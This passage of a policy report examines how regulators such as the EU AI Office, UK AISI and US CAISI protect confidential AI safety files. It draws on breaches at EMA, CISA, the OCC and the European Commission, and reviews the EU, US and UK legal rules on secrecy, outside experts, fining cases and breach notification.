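No public evidence shows that any of the three attacks reached the EU AI Office's files. The system attacked in January managed phones and the account attacked in March ran public websites, and neither is an obvious place to keep a Model Report. But a leak cannot be ruled out, because CERT-EU did not name the 71 clients and the Commission has declined to say how far the October attack spread or whether it is over. The October attack also came about two months after the office sent its first formal requests for information, when it probably held more sensitive material than before.

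### Medicines and chemical plants

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, disclosed in December 2020 that hackers had broken into its systems. The breach affected one IT application. EMA reported that the hackers had mainly looked for data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines and had opened documents belonging to companies. Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna acknowledged that these included documents from their vaccine applications. It is unclear how long the hackers had access, but The Independent's *EU regulator* reports that the emails and documents dated from November.

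The EMA breach is probably the closest European parallel to a theft from the EU AI Office. EMA held companies' unpublished evidence that their products were safe, when there was worldwide interest in that evidence. EMA confirmed that some of the stolen documents appeared online in January 2021. It then found that someone had deliberately altered them before they were posted (Mezher 2021, *Cyberattack*).

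An altered leak would be hard for an AI company to deal with. Thieves could steal a test report, change a score to make a popular model look far more dangerous than it was, and publish the result. The company could deny the score, but to prove it false, it might have to publish the real report, including the parts it wanted to keep secret. Before then, a government that reacted quickly to the fake could do a lot of harm. Governments can act quickly, as in June 2026, when US export controls took Fable 5 offline within days of the government learning about one jailbreak.

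In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran a database of security information about chemical plants. High-risk plants had to submit plans describing their barriers, alarms and computer defences, and assessments of their own vulnerabilities that included the location of their security features. These files resemble what AI companies tell a government AI office about their safeguards, because in both cases the owner of something dangerous tells a regulator where its protection is weak.

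An intruder was in the system from 23 to 26 January 2024. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the attacker installed a web shell (a hidden program for running commands remotely) on an Ivanti remote-access device and used the shell several times over two days. CISA noticed the intrusion on 26 January and took the system offline. It found no evidence that the attacker had taken any data or got beyond the Ivanti device. CISA had also encrypted the files and kept the keys where an attacker with this kind of access could not reach them.

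That is about as well as a breach can go, but CISA still could not rule out that the intruder had seen the files, and the number of people potentially affected made it a "major incident" under US law. Plants had submitted people's details for vetting from December 2015 to July 2023, so an intruder with fuller access could have found about seven and a half years of material. An AI office that keeps every report it receives will build up a similar archive.

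The formal notice to plants (CISA, 2024) is dated 20 June, 146 days after the agency found the intruder. TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* describes it as the first official disclosure, although officials had acknowledged the breach to journalists since March. A delay this long may not matter much for a plant's fences and alarms, because nobody can rebuild them in a week, but it would matter a lot for a jailbreak that the provider could have blocked within days.

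CISA also could not directly warn the workers whose names the plants had submitted for checks against terrorist links, because it had never collected their contact details. Collecting less data had protected the workers' privacy, but it meant CISA had to ask the plants to tell them about the breach.

### The American bank regulator

Intruders broke into the email system of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. They had access for about 21 months, from May 2023 until February 2025, according to Banking Dive, which cites Bloomberg's account of a draft letter to Congress. They got into more than 100 accounts, including those of senior officials, and roughly 150,000 emails.

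The breach came through a service account, which is used by a program rather than a person. It had administrator rights, so whoever controlled it could open staff mailboxes. Microsoft, which hosted the email, noticed the unusual behaviour and told the OCC on 11 February 2025. In a letter to the heads of banks, the OCC (2025) wrote that it had since tightened its oversight of the contractor managing its email system. Acting Comptroller Rodney Hood blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for any warnings the agency had missed.

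The OCC shut the intruders out on 12 February. On 26 February it announced that a "limited number" of accounts had been affected and that there was no sign of any impact on the financial sector. On 8 April it told Congress that the stolen emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Bloomberg reported the same day that more than 100 accounts were involved. US rules give banks 36 hours to tell the OCC about a serious computer incident of their own.

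The change has an innocent explanation. Investigators can quickly see which accounts an intruder opened, but reading 150,000 emails takes weeks. Early statements about a breach therefore tend to describe what investigators have found so far, which is usually less than the thief took. A provider whose secrets were in the files would do better to assume they were stolen and start repairing the damage than to wait for the full review.

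The emails may have contained more than financial data. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that banks regularly send the OCC descriptions of their cyber defences and assessments of their vulnerabilities. They also send the agency National Security Letters, which are secret government demands that can identify the targets of counterterrorism investigations. Two months after the discovery, the OCC had not told banks whether any cybersecurity material was among the stolen emails.

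The OCC had dedicated systems for exchanging files with banks and ordered a review of them as a precaution, but the known theft was from ordinary email. An AI office could easily lose files the same way. It may keep a Model Report in a well-protected store, but officials have to discuss the report, and the store doesn't protect a copy attached to an email or a paragraph pasted into a message.

The six breaches differ a great deal in how long the intruders stayed and how soon the public heard:

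| Breach | Time intruders had access | Time from detection to official public notice | What they took |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA, 2020 | Unclear | Unclear | Companies' vaccine documents |
| CISA chemical database, 2024 | About 3 days | 146 days | Nothing, as far as CISA could tell |
| OCC email, 2023–2025 | About 21 months | 15 days, then 56 days for the full seriousness | Emails with bank supervision files |
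| Commission mobile devices, January 2026 | Unclear, but under 9 hours after detection | 7 days | Possibly staff contact details |
| Commission web hosting, March 2026 | About 6 days | 3 days | 91.7 GB of website data, compressed |
| Commission applications, October 2026 | Unclear | 28 days | Names and email addresses of EU Academy users, perhaps more |

### How the banks reacted

JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending information to the OCC electronically in April 2025. Bank of America did the same, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Banking Dive. Some banks had first learned from Bloomberg how serious the breach was.

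Citigroup carried on as before. Robertson and colleagues point out that an earlier OCC order had put it under closer supervision than its competitors, so it may have felt less free to refuse. A source told Banking Dive that Citigroup did not send classified information by email anyway.

Supervision continued, because OCC examiners who worked inside the banks could still look at records there. But David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, told Bloomberg that the banks' refusal signalled "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC". Some of the largest banks held information back even though banks need the regulator's approval for much of what they do and have a legal duty to open their books.

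An AI office that relies on companies' goodwill would be in a weaker position. If the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart CAISI lost a company's files, the company could immediately stop sharing information without breaking any law. The public would then lose the benefit of outside testing, in addition to any harm from the leak itself. The EU AI Office can fine a company that refuses to share information, but the company could still respond slowly, send the minimum and argue over every question.

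The banks' pause eventually led to new guidance on handling sensitive bank data. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation worked with the industry after the breach and then published the guidance, according to *For Examiner Eyes Only* by SIFMA, a securities industry trade association. The regulators now rely more on access that the bank controls, through its own computer systems or on its premises, and they give extra protection to the most sensitive information. SIFMA and its partners want regulators to go further, and recommend that banks send summaries or excerpts instead of whole documents, remove details such as internal network addresses, and let only examiners with a proven need see the material.

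The trade groups have an interest in giving regulators less. Apart from their security argument, they also argue that examiners often don't need such detail. But an examiner who sees only excerpts the bank has chosen may miss whatever the bank left out.

### The companies' own record

AI companies lose secrets too. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model then open only to selected organisations. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on security at AI companies, reports that the group used access Anthropic had given to an outside contractor, and got in on the day the limited release began. The group could apparently use the model, but the commentary does not describe any theft of its weights.

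The commentary lists several earlier lapses at AI companies. In March 2026 Anthropic misconfigured its website's publishing system, which made information about Mythos Preview public before the company intended. Later that month it accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. Contractors and mistakes have caused problems at AI companies as well as in the public sector.

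*Closing the AI Security Gap* places the leading companies' security at roughly the third of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at this level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the best-equipped states. Those states would also be the most likely to attack an AI office, and they could target either a company or the office, whichever was easier to break into.

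These cases don't show whether companies are safer than regulators, because the public record of company breaches is probably less complete. Public bodies often have to report their breaches. The OCC, for example, told Congress about its email breach because a federal law required it to. A company can more easily keep quiet about a theft of its own secrets, at least if no customers' personal data was involved.

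The risk that matters for policy is the risk the office adds, because the company keeps a copy of every file it sends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a file has a 20 percent chance of leaking from the company over some period and an independent 10 percent chance of leaking from the office. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28 percent, so the office adds 8 percentage points. If the company's own risk were only 1 percent, the total would be about 11 percent, and nearly all of it would come from the office. A company with excellent security therefore has more reason to worry about handing over files than a company with poor security.

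Files that the office creates itself are different because the provider does not have a copy at first. If a government tester discovers a jailbreak, the provider's security has no effect on whether the details leak before the provider learns of them.

### How likely is a leak from an AI office?

No leak of confidential model-safety files from an AI office appears to be publicly known, but this is only mildly reassuring because the offices are so new.

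The British and American offices are each about three years old, and the EU AI Office has been entitled to providers' information since August 2025, about 16 months. Together that makes roughly seven years of experience. Suppose leaks happen at random, at the same average rate in every office. If that rate were 0.43 leaks a year, or one every 28 months, the chance of seven years without a leak would be e^(−0.43 × 7), or about 5 percent. By the usual statistical standard, seven years without a leak therefore rule out rates above 0.43 a year, but not lower rates such as one leak per office every three years.

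Even this assumes that someone notices every leak immediately. At the OCC, nobody noticed for about 21 months. If a leak from an AI office could stay hidden that long, the lack of known leaks in the last 21 months is weak evidence, and the EU AI Office has existed for no longer than that. Excluding those months leaves about 15 months each for the British and American offices, or two and a half years in total. The same calculation then rules out only rates above 1.2 leaks a year.

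The breaches at other regulators show that such leaks are possible, but we can't calculate a rate from them either. These cases are well known because security failed, and there is no matching list of regulators that kept similar files safe over the same years. CERT-EU's count is better in this respect because it covers all EU bodies, whether or not they made the news. It recorded 15 significant incidents in 2024 and nine in 2025, and CERT-EU does not take the fall as a sign of better defences. But many significant incidents involve no confidential company files. Two of the nine in 2025 began in industrial control systems, which run things like building equipment.

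The Commission disclosed three incidents in 2026. If three a year is normal, the risk to the EU AI Office depends on what share of attacks on the Commission reach the office's files. Nobody outside the Commission knows this share, so the table uses several guesses and assumes that incidents are independent.

| Share of Commission incidents that reach the office's files | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Chance in five years |
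|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 14% |
| 1 in 20 | 14% | 54% |
| 1 in 5 | 49% | 96% |

The answers range from a small risk to near certainty, depending almost entirely on how well the office separates its files from the rest of the Commission. None of the three attacks of 2026 is known to have reached the office, which is weak evidence that the share is not very high. But those attacks hit a phone-management system, public websites and mainly staff tools, whereas a state that wanted model-safety files would look for them. The table leaves out press leaks, wrong attachments and failed redactions, which would add to the total.

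Past rates may also understate future risk, because AI tools now let attackers find and use software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites a Google estimate that attackers now begin using a flaw, on average, seven days before a fix exists. Martin reports an FBI warning that some intrusions with ARTEX went from picking a target to privileged access in under three hours. Software flaws were already the most common way into EU bodies in 2025, when seven of the nine significant incidents began with them, so these bodies will be easier to breach if flaws become easier to exploit.

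Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first, and it is too early to tell which side will gain more. Either way, faster attacks make early detection more valuable. CISA caught its intruder in three days and found no sign of stolen files, while the intruders at the OCC had access to email for 21 months.

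## What must an AI office do to protect what it receives?

The EU AI Office must keep providers' information secret, protect it against hackers and delete it once it is no longer needed. These duties come from the AI Act, the EU treaties, a 2023 law on the institutions' cybersecurity, and two sets of detailed rules on outside experts and fining cases. All of them apply as of December 2026. The rules are fairly precise about who may show a provider's file to whom, but they let the office decide how well to guard the file and give the provider no clear right to be told about a leak. A Model Report is a good example because nearly all of these rules can apply to it.

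### What the office may request and keep

Article 78 of the AI Act covers the report as soon as it arrives. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as public and national security. The security requirement matters because a transcript containing a model's instructions for growing a pathogen might have no value to a competitor, and so might not count as a trade secret.

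Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risks and using their legal powers. This rule limits formal requests for information, where officials choose the questions. It limits Model Reports less, because the Code of Practice fixes their contents in advance and signatories send them without being asked. An official who needs only the part on security still receives any sample answers from the provider's tests about pathogens.

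The office must also delete data as soon as it no longer needs it for its original purpose. Article 78 sets no time limit, and the office could find good reasons to keep a file for a long time, such as its possible use as evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs evaluations of models and fining cases, gives the Commission five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information about the infringement restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, not counting time spent in court.

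Suppose a provider breaks the rules on 1 September 2026. The Commission can normally fine it until 1 September 2031. If the Commission sends a request for information on 1 June 2031, the deadline moves to 1 June 2036. An official could reasonably argue that the office needs the file until then.

The longer an office keeps files, the more a thief can steal at once. An office that receives 30 sensitive documents a year holds about 15 at any time if it deletes each one after six months, but eventually holds 300 if it keeps each one for ten years.

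The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left Article 78 unchanged but adds to the information the office will hold. The office now also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot whose developer also trained the underlying model. For these systems, it can inspect business premises in the EU and copy records. It can also appoint outside experts and auditors to help with monitoring, and it must share their findings with the relevant national authorities, each of which could then leak them.

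### Officials' duty of secrecy

The officials who read the report have a personal duty of secrecy under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (consolidated text, European Union, 2016). The duty covers officials, committee members and other EU staff, and continues after they leave their jobs. They must not disclose, for example, information about companies' business relations or costs.

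Professional secrecy probably covers a jailbreak too. In *Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission* (2006), an EU court held that information falls under professional secrecy if few people know it, its disclosure could seriously harm the supplier or a third party, and the interests at stake deserve protection. An unfixed weakness in a popular model should qualify, since criminals could use it to harm people with no connection to the provider.

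An official who breaks the duty of confidentiality faces disciplinary action, up to dismissal. That may deter deliberate leaks, but it does little to prevent an official from attaching the wrong file to an email, and nothing to stop a hacker.

The treaty also doesn't require the office to vet officials before giving them access. The AI Act requires vetting in one narrow case. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are the providers of certain high-risk AI systems, the technical documentation stays on their premises, and only supervisory staff with a security clearance may see it. The Act sets no similar condition for a Model Report, even one that describes how much a model can help with a biological weapon.

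The Commission could get the same result by classifying the most dangerous passages. Under its security rules, staff need a clearance to read anything marked "EU Confidential" or higher. But officials would then have to work on separate systems, and outside experts without a clearance couldn't help them.

Members of the public can also request the report under a 2001 regulation on access to EU documents. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine public security. It must also refuse if release would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. The Commission should therefore find it easy to withhold a transcript about pathogens, but harder to withhold a test result that is merely embarrassing.

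### Sending and storing the report

Providers must submit Model Reports, safety frameworks and serious incident reports through a platform called EU SEND. According to the European Commission, the platform keeps documents confidential and prevents anyone from altering them.

Article 14 of Regulation 2026/1755 sets a similar rule for evaluations and fining cases. Documents must be sent digitally in both directions, with a qualified electronic signature, the strongest kind in EU law. The signature shows who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since. This could help a provider expose a doctored leak, like the altered vaccine documents from the European Medicines Agency. However, a thief could post the text without the signature.

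A provider can't choose to deliver its most dangerous information on paper. The Commission accepts registered mail only when exceptional circumstances make digital transmission impossible or exceedingly difficult, and hand delivery only when mail is also impossible or exceedingly difficult. The Commission decides how live data from a model is shared and for how long, though it may first invite the provider to propose another method.

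Once the report is on the Commission's computers, Regulation 2023/2841 applies, which the Council of the European Union (2023) and the European Parliament adopted to improve cybersecurity across the EU's institutions. Every EU body must make multifactor login the norm, use encryption, look for malware and set security criteria for the software it uses. It must also take concrete steps towards "zero trust", in which a system keeps checking users and devices even after they are inside the network.

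These are sensible measures against the kinds of attack EU bodies have suffered. According to EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2023/2841* (2023), the regulation took effect on 7 January 2024, so the 20-month deadline for the measures passed in September 2025. All three attacks the Commission disclosed in 2026 came after the deadline. The Commission may still have complied with the law, because the regulation requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and a body can take those and still have a breach.

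Neither Article 78 nor Regulation 2023/2841 names a technical standard that the office must meet. EU bodies have to consider the state of the art and, where applicable, European and international standards. General wording has some advantages, since a detailed standard can go out of date and the regulation covers small agencies as well as the Commission. But it gives providers no definite standard to measure the office against. The Code of Practice makes signatories define which attackers, including insiders, their own security should stop. The office doesn't have to publish a comparable goal for the files it receives from them.

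Enforcement is also fairly weak. A board of representatives from the EU's institutions can't fine an EU body that falls short, but it can warn the body, ask for an audit, and recommend that member states and other EU bodies temporarily stop sending it data. That recommendation wouldn't cover companies, so a provider would still have to report to the Commission even if the board considered the Commission's systems unsafe. The Commission has a seat on the board and runs its secretariat, but it can't vote on compliance measures against itself.

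The cybersecurity regulation excludes systems that handle classified information. The Commission proposed it together with an information-security law that would set minimum rules for all EU bodies. Parliament and the Council had not started negotiating the information-security law when the Commission announced the cybersecurity regulation in *New rules to boost cybersecurity of the EU institutions* (2023). The Commission must review the cybersecurity regulation by 8 January 2027, which is an early chance to address some of the gaps.

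### Outside experts

Independent experts who evaluate a model for the Commission may need the Model Report to plan their tests. Article 2 of Regulation 2026/1755 allows access even to the model's weights, so an expert could obtain something much more valuable than the report.

Article 3 requires the Commission, before appointing an expert, to assess whether they have, or have access to, information-security procedures. The expert must commit to keeping appropriate procedures in place throughout the appointment. Article 339 and the AI Act's rules on necessity, cybersecurity and deletion also apply to experts. The Commission may end the appointment of any expert who doesn't adequately protect confidential information.

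How strict this is in practice will depend on the Commission. Article 3 doesn't name a security standard or require a background check or an inspection of the expert's computers. The commitment to keep security procedures in place also ends with the appointment. An expert who kept a copy afterwards would break the duty to delete it, but the Commission might never find out.

Providers may object to an expert who doesn't meet the Act's criteria, which are expertise, independence and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. Poor computer security is not an explicit ground for objection. A provider could argue that an expert who is careless about security isn't diligent, but it can't veto the expert.

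Separate rules cover the Scientific Panel, which the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires members to follow Article 339 and the Commission's security rules for classified and sensitive information. The Commission can dismiss members who don't.

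The panel can ask the office to get information from a provider if at least a third of its members (20 of 60) agree. The request must show that the panel can't do its task without the information and isn't asking for more than it needs. If the office agrees, the Commission asks the provider. Only the member leading the task and the contributors, normally two, may read the answer, and only for a limited time. The leader must first describe how they will keep it confidential, and the office can refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

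These are good rules, and the office could adopt similar ones for its own staff. But they clearly apply only to information that the Commission requests on the panel's behalf. If the office consults panel members about a Model Report it already has, the general duties of secrecy apply, but the limit of three readers may not.

More people may see the evidence when the panel issues a "qualified alert", its formal warning to the office about a systemic risk. An alert needs votes from a majority of the panel, which is at least 31 members if all 60 seats are filled. Members would reasonably want to see the evidence before voting, so an alert about a jailbreak could reveal the details to all 60. The office must provide a secure interface for sending the alert, but the regulation leaves the members' earlier discussions largely to the panel's rules of procedure.

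### Fining cases

If the Commission plans to fine a provider, it must first send its preliminary findings and let the provider defend itself. Article 8 of Regulation 2026/1755 then entitles the provider to see every document that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets blacked out. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the provider can normally read the whole unredacted file, on terms that the Commission sets. The Commission must know their names in advance.

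This creates a risk for companies that aren't accused of anything. If the Commission accuses company B of having weak safeguards and puts company A's Model Report in the file for comparison, B's outside technical experts could read A's report in full. They aren't allowed to show it to B or use it outside the case and related proceedings. If they go to work for B or one of its competitors during the investigation or within three years of its end, they must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. But Article 8 doesn't forbid them from taking such a job, and they would still remember how A's monitoring works. Few people know enough about advanced models to do this work, and many of them are likely to want to work for an AI company at some point.

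The Commission can limit the risk by requiring the experts to read documents on its own premises. In exceptional circumstances, it can also withhold or redact a document if the likely harm to the company that supplied it outweighs the accused company's need to see it. Because this test doesn't include harm to the public, the Commission might have to rely on Article 78's protection of public security to withhold a dangerous biology transcript.

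A company accused of an infringement has no right to see the Commission's internal documents, which may include notes by the Commission's testers. But the Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove the infringement. If the alleged infringement is that a model's safeguards don't work, the best proof may be a prompt that gets past them.

Article 9 deals with disagreements about what is secret. The Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a version of the document without the secrets and briefly describe everything it removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

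The Commission may also decide that it can disclose information despite a company's confidentiality claim, either because the information isn't confidential or because there is an overriding interest in disclosure. It must then tell the company, which has one week to object. If the company objects, the Commission may adopt a reasoned decision to disclose, but must wait at least another week before acting on it. The company can use that week to ask the EU's General Court to stop the disclosure.

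In EU competition cases, a hearing officer who is independent of the investigating team rules on such disputes. Regulation 2026/1755 creates no such role for AI cases, so the Commission rules on objections to its own plan. The one-week limit may be a bigger problem. It is probably enough time for lawyers to explain why a training method is a trade secret, but it is short if engineers have to work out whether a paragraph would help an attacker, especially if they also have to fix the weakness before publication.

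Articles 8 and 9 are untested, because the Commission had not announced a fining case against a provider of a general-purpose model by early December 2026. The procedure in Article 9 applies only after the Commission opens such a case. Until then, Article 78 protects the file but gives the provider no procedure for objecting to a disclosure.

### Notice after a breach

Suppose hackers copy the Model Report from the Commission's systems. Under Regulation 2023/2841, the Commission must warn CERT-EU within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month after that. It must also inform the cybersecurity authorities of the country where it is located within 24 hours.

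None of these rules clearly requires the Commission to tell the provider about a breach. The closest is a duty to tell users of an affected system how they can protect themselves. A provider that uploads documents to EU SEND is arguably a user of that platform, so it could expect a warning if hackers broke into the platform. But the provider isn't a user of an official's mailbox or the office's internal archive, either of which could easily hold a copy of its report.

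People whose personal data is in the file have a clearer right to be told about a breach, because EU data protection law requires EU institutions to inform individuals when a breach puts them at high risk. If an incident report were stolen, an engineer whose private details were in it might therefore be entitled to a notice, but the engineer's employer might not be, even if the report described a jailbreak the employer hadn't fixed. Providers, however, must report their own serious breaches to the office within days.

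The Commission can still warn a provider voluntarily, and would have good reason to, but only a fixed deadline would guarantee a prompt warning. After the October attack, the Commission argued that publicity about its defences could weaken them. That is a reason to delay a public announcement, but not to delay a confidential warning to the affected provider.

### Who can read one Model Report?

The report can also leave the EU's institutions. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, the office may request model documentation on behalf of national authorities when those authorities strictly need it for supervision. Under Article 78, the Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement between them guarantees adequate confidentiality. The table lists the stages the report could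 reach.

| Stage | Who can read the report | Main limits | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and review | Commission staff who work on the model | Article 78, duty of secrecy | Vetting, a named security standard |
| Sharing with other authorities | National authorities, and foreign regulators with a confidentiality agreement | Necessity and confidentiality | How well each recipient protects its copy |
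| Advice from the Scientific Panel | The members on the task, normally three | Declaration of confidentiality, Commission security rules | Whether the limit of three covers files the office already has |
| Qualified alert | Possibly all 60 panel members | The same duties of secrecy | How members share evidence before they vote |
| Evaluation of the model | Independent experts | Security procedures, duty to delete | Vetting, inspections, checks after the appointment |
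| Fining case against the provider | The provider's own outside advisers | Terms of disclosure | Little, since the provider wrote the report |
| Fining case against a rival | The rival's outside advisers in full, and the rival itself with redactions | Terms of disclosure, ban on other uses | Later jobs with competitors |
| Storage | Staff with access to the archive | Deletion when no longer needed | The number of years |

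Most reports will probably never go beyond the Commission's own staff. Those that do are likely to concern models that worry the office, and are also more likely to describe serious weaknesses.

### The United States

Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime punishable by a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The employee also loses their job.

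The public can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a person or company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A document a company gives to CAISI under a confidentiality agreement should meet that test. A 1987 executive order also requires agencies to notify a company before releasing information it has marked as confidential, and to consider its objections.

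The exemption is less certain to cover a jailbreak that CAISI's own testers discover, because the government didn't obtain it from the company. CAISI would have to argue that its notes reveal information the company supplied, or rely on another exemption, such as the one for classified material. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act is broader because it covers all information that authorities obtain in carrying out their tasks.

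The US also names the security standards that federal agencies must follow. They come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. NIST's catalogue of security controls includes staff screening, access limits and logging. An outsider can at least compare an agency's practice with the catalogue, as inspectors general do. But the bank regulator, the OCC, was subject to the same standards during the 21 months that intruders had access to its email.

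Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, the largest developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of risks from internal use of their models. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know and protect the summaries from unauthorised access. The law exempts the summaries, along with incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, from public-records requests. State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they must first strongly consider trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. SB 53 doesn't require the office to tell a developer about a leak.

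Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act isn't in force yet, so nobody can judge how tightly the new office will restrict access.

The federal framework for testing models before release is even harder to judge, because the government hasn't published it. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create it, and leading AI companies agreed to it at a White House meeting on 4 August. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that developers can voluntarily give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials from several parts of the administration review the model, so more people probably see it than if one agency did the review.

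The reported security terms are stricter than anything in the EU's published rules. The government would hold the models in high-security environments and log access in detail. Nolan also cites an Axios report that "employees would be limited from accessing models". She takes this to mean the company's staff, though it could also refer to government employees. If she is right, the review would reduce the risk of a leak from the company as well as from the government.

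The day before the White House meeting, five senators sent the administration a letter about the process, asking, among other things, how it would protect confidential business information when it restricts a model (U.S. Senate, 2026). *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that the government was still withholding information about the framework.

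The government may have good reasons to keep some of this secret, such as the tests themselves. The case for hiding the basic security terms is weaker. An attacker would gain little from knowing which agency is accountable for a leak or how soon the company would hear about it, but smaller developers could use that information to decide whether to take part.

### The United Kingdom

The detailed terms of UK AISI's agreements with companies are mostly not public. The government published the memorandums of understanding it signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but neither is legally binding. Companies have some protection even without a contract, because English law recognises a duty of confidence when someone receives information they know is confidential.

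The Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers the institute because it is part of a ministry. The institute doesn't have to release information it obtained from someone else if that party could sue for breach of confidence over the disclosure. This exemption should cover most of what companies send. As in the United States, it fits less well when the institute's own testers find a jailbreak. The institute could then rely on the exemptions for commercial interests or national security, but it would have to weigh the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in secrecy. A working jailbreak would almost certainly stay secret, but the institute might have to release a description of a weakness that the company has since fixed.

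A British official who leaks on purpose can face prosecution under the Official Secrets Act 1989. The Act mainly concerns intelligence, defence and international relations, but it also covers disclosures by civil servants that are likely to result in crime. That could well include leaking a jailbreak that still lets people use a model for cyberattacks.

The institute also vets its staff. In its job advertisements, it has required a baseline security check, including a criminal record check, and strongly preferred people who can get counter-terrorism clearance. That is more than EU law requires of the officials who read a Model Report. The unpublished agreements determine how soon the institute would have to tell a company about a leak.

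## What have AI companies asked for before they hand over more?

AI companies have publicly asked governments to collect less confidential information and protect it better. The fullest record of these requests comes from the European Commission's consultation on Regulation 2026/1755, which governs how the Commission evaluates models and fines providers. The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026, took comments until 9 April and adopted the final text on 20 July.

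Most of the detailed demands came from trade associations. CCIA Europe (2026) responded for computer, communications and internet companies, and BSA (2026) for makers of business software. BSA lists OpenAI and Microsoft as members, but not Anthropic, Google or Meta. Its response has to be acceptable to all its members, so it is only a rough guide to what OpenAI wants. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the trade association DIGITALEUROPE may have sent their own responses, but none is well known. The best-documented case of a single company negotiating terms is Anthropic's talks with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

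The March theft from the Commission's web hosting became public 13 days before the consultation closed. Neither association mentioned the theft or any other part of the Commission's security record. They based their arguments on the wording of the AI Act and the sensitivity of the material.

### Checks on people

The draft let the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. CCIA Europe wanted providers to have a formal right to object to these experts. A provider may know things about an expert that the Commission doesn't, such as ties to a competitor or an old lawsuit.

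CCIA Europe also worried that an expert who evaluated several competing providers might accidentally reveal one company's secrets to another, or give them all the same advice. If five companies adopt the same filter on an expert's recommendation, one jailbreak may work against all five. The group opposed appointing experts directly from the Scientific Panel, because the panel's job is to warn the EU AI Office about risks. A member who had voted for a warning about a model could be hired to test whether the warning was right.

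The Future of Life Institute also wanted stricter rules on experts, mainly because it feared they would be too friendly to the industry. Writing for the institute in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) pointed out that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for a drug company in the previous three years, while the draft covered only the previous 12 months. He proposed that evaluators publish their interests and not take jobs with providers for 12 months after an appointment. The waiting period was meant to stop experts from writing favorable assessments in the hope of a job, but it would also prevent them from taking one company's secrets straight to another.

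For the first two years, however, Uuk would let evaluators come directly from AI companies, because few others have the skills. After August 2028, a recent conflict of interest with any provider would disqualify them. The early period might alarm providers, since someone who left a rival a month earlier could be examining their model. But a ban from the start might leave the Commission with hardly any qualified evaluators.

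The final regulation lets providers send "reasoned observations" about an expert whom the Commission has appointed, which is weaker than a right to object. The Commission may end the appointment if these observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert fails the Act's criteria. A company that has only heard rumours of a conflict of interest would struggle to meet that standard. The regulation also doesn't pause the evaluation while the Commission considers the complaint. Experts must now declare their interests, as Uuk wanted, but they may take a job with a provider as soon as their appointment ends.

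Neither association asked for background checks on the Commission's officials or for an outside audit of the office's staff. This is surprising, because officials will read nearly every confidential report, while outside experts will read only a few. The associations may have overlooked officials because the draft hardly mentioned them, though it dealt with experts in detail. Companies may also have been reluctant to question the honesty of people who can fine them. The closest either association came to demanding a staff audit was to insist on logs, which would show a provider what officials had done with its model.

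### Security procedures

CCIA Europe objected that the draft told the Commission only to "take into account" whether an expert had security procedures. It wanted the procedures to be mandatory and the Commission to verify them. An expert can easily write a policy requiring encrypted laptops, but the Commission would have to check the laptop to know whether the expert follows it. CCIA Europe also wanted a strict duty to delete data when an expert's contract ends.

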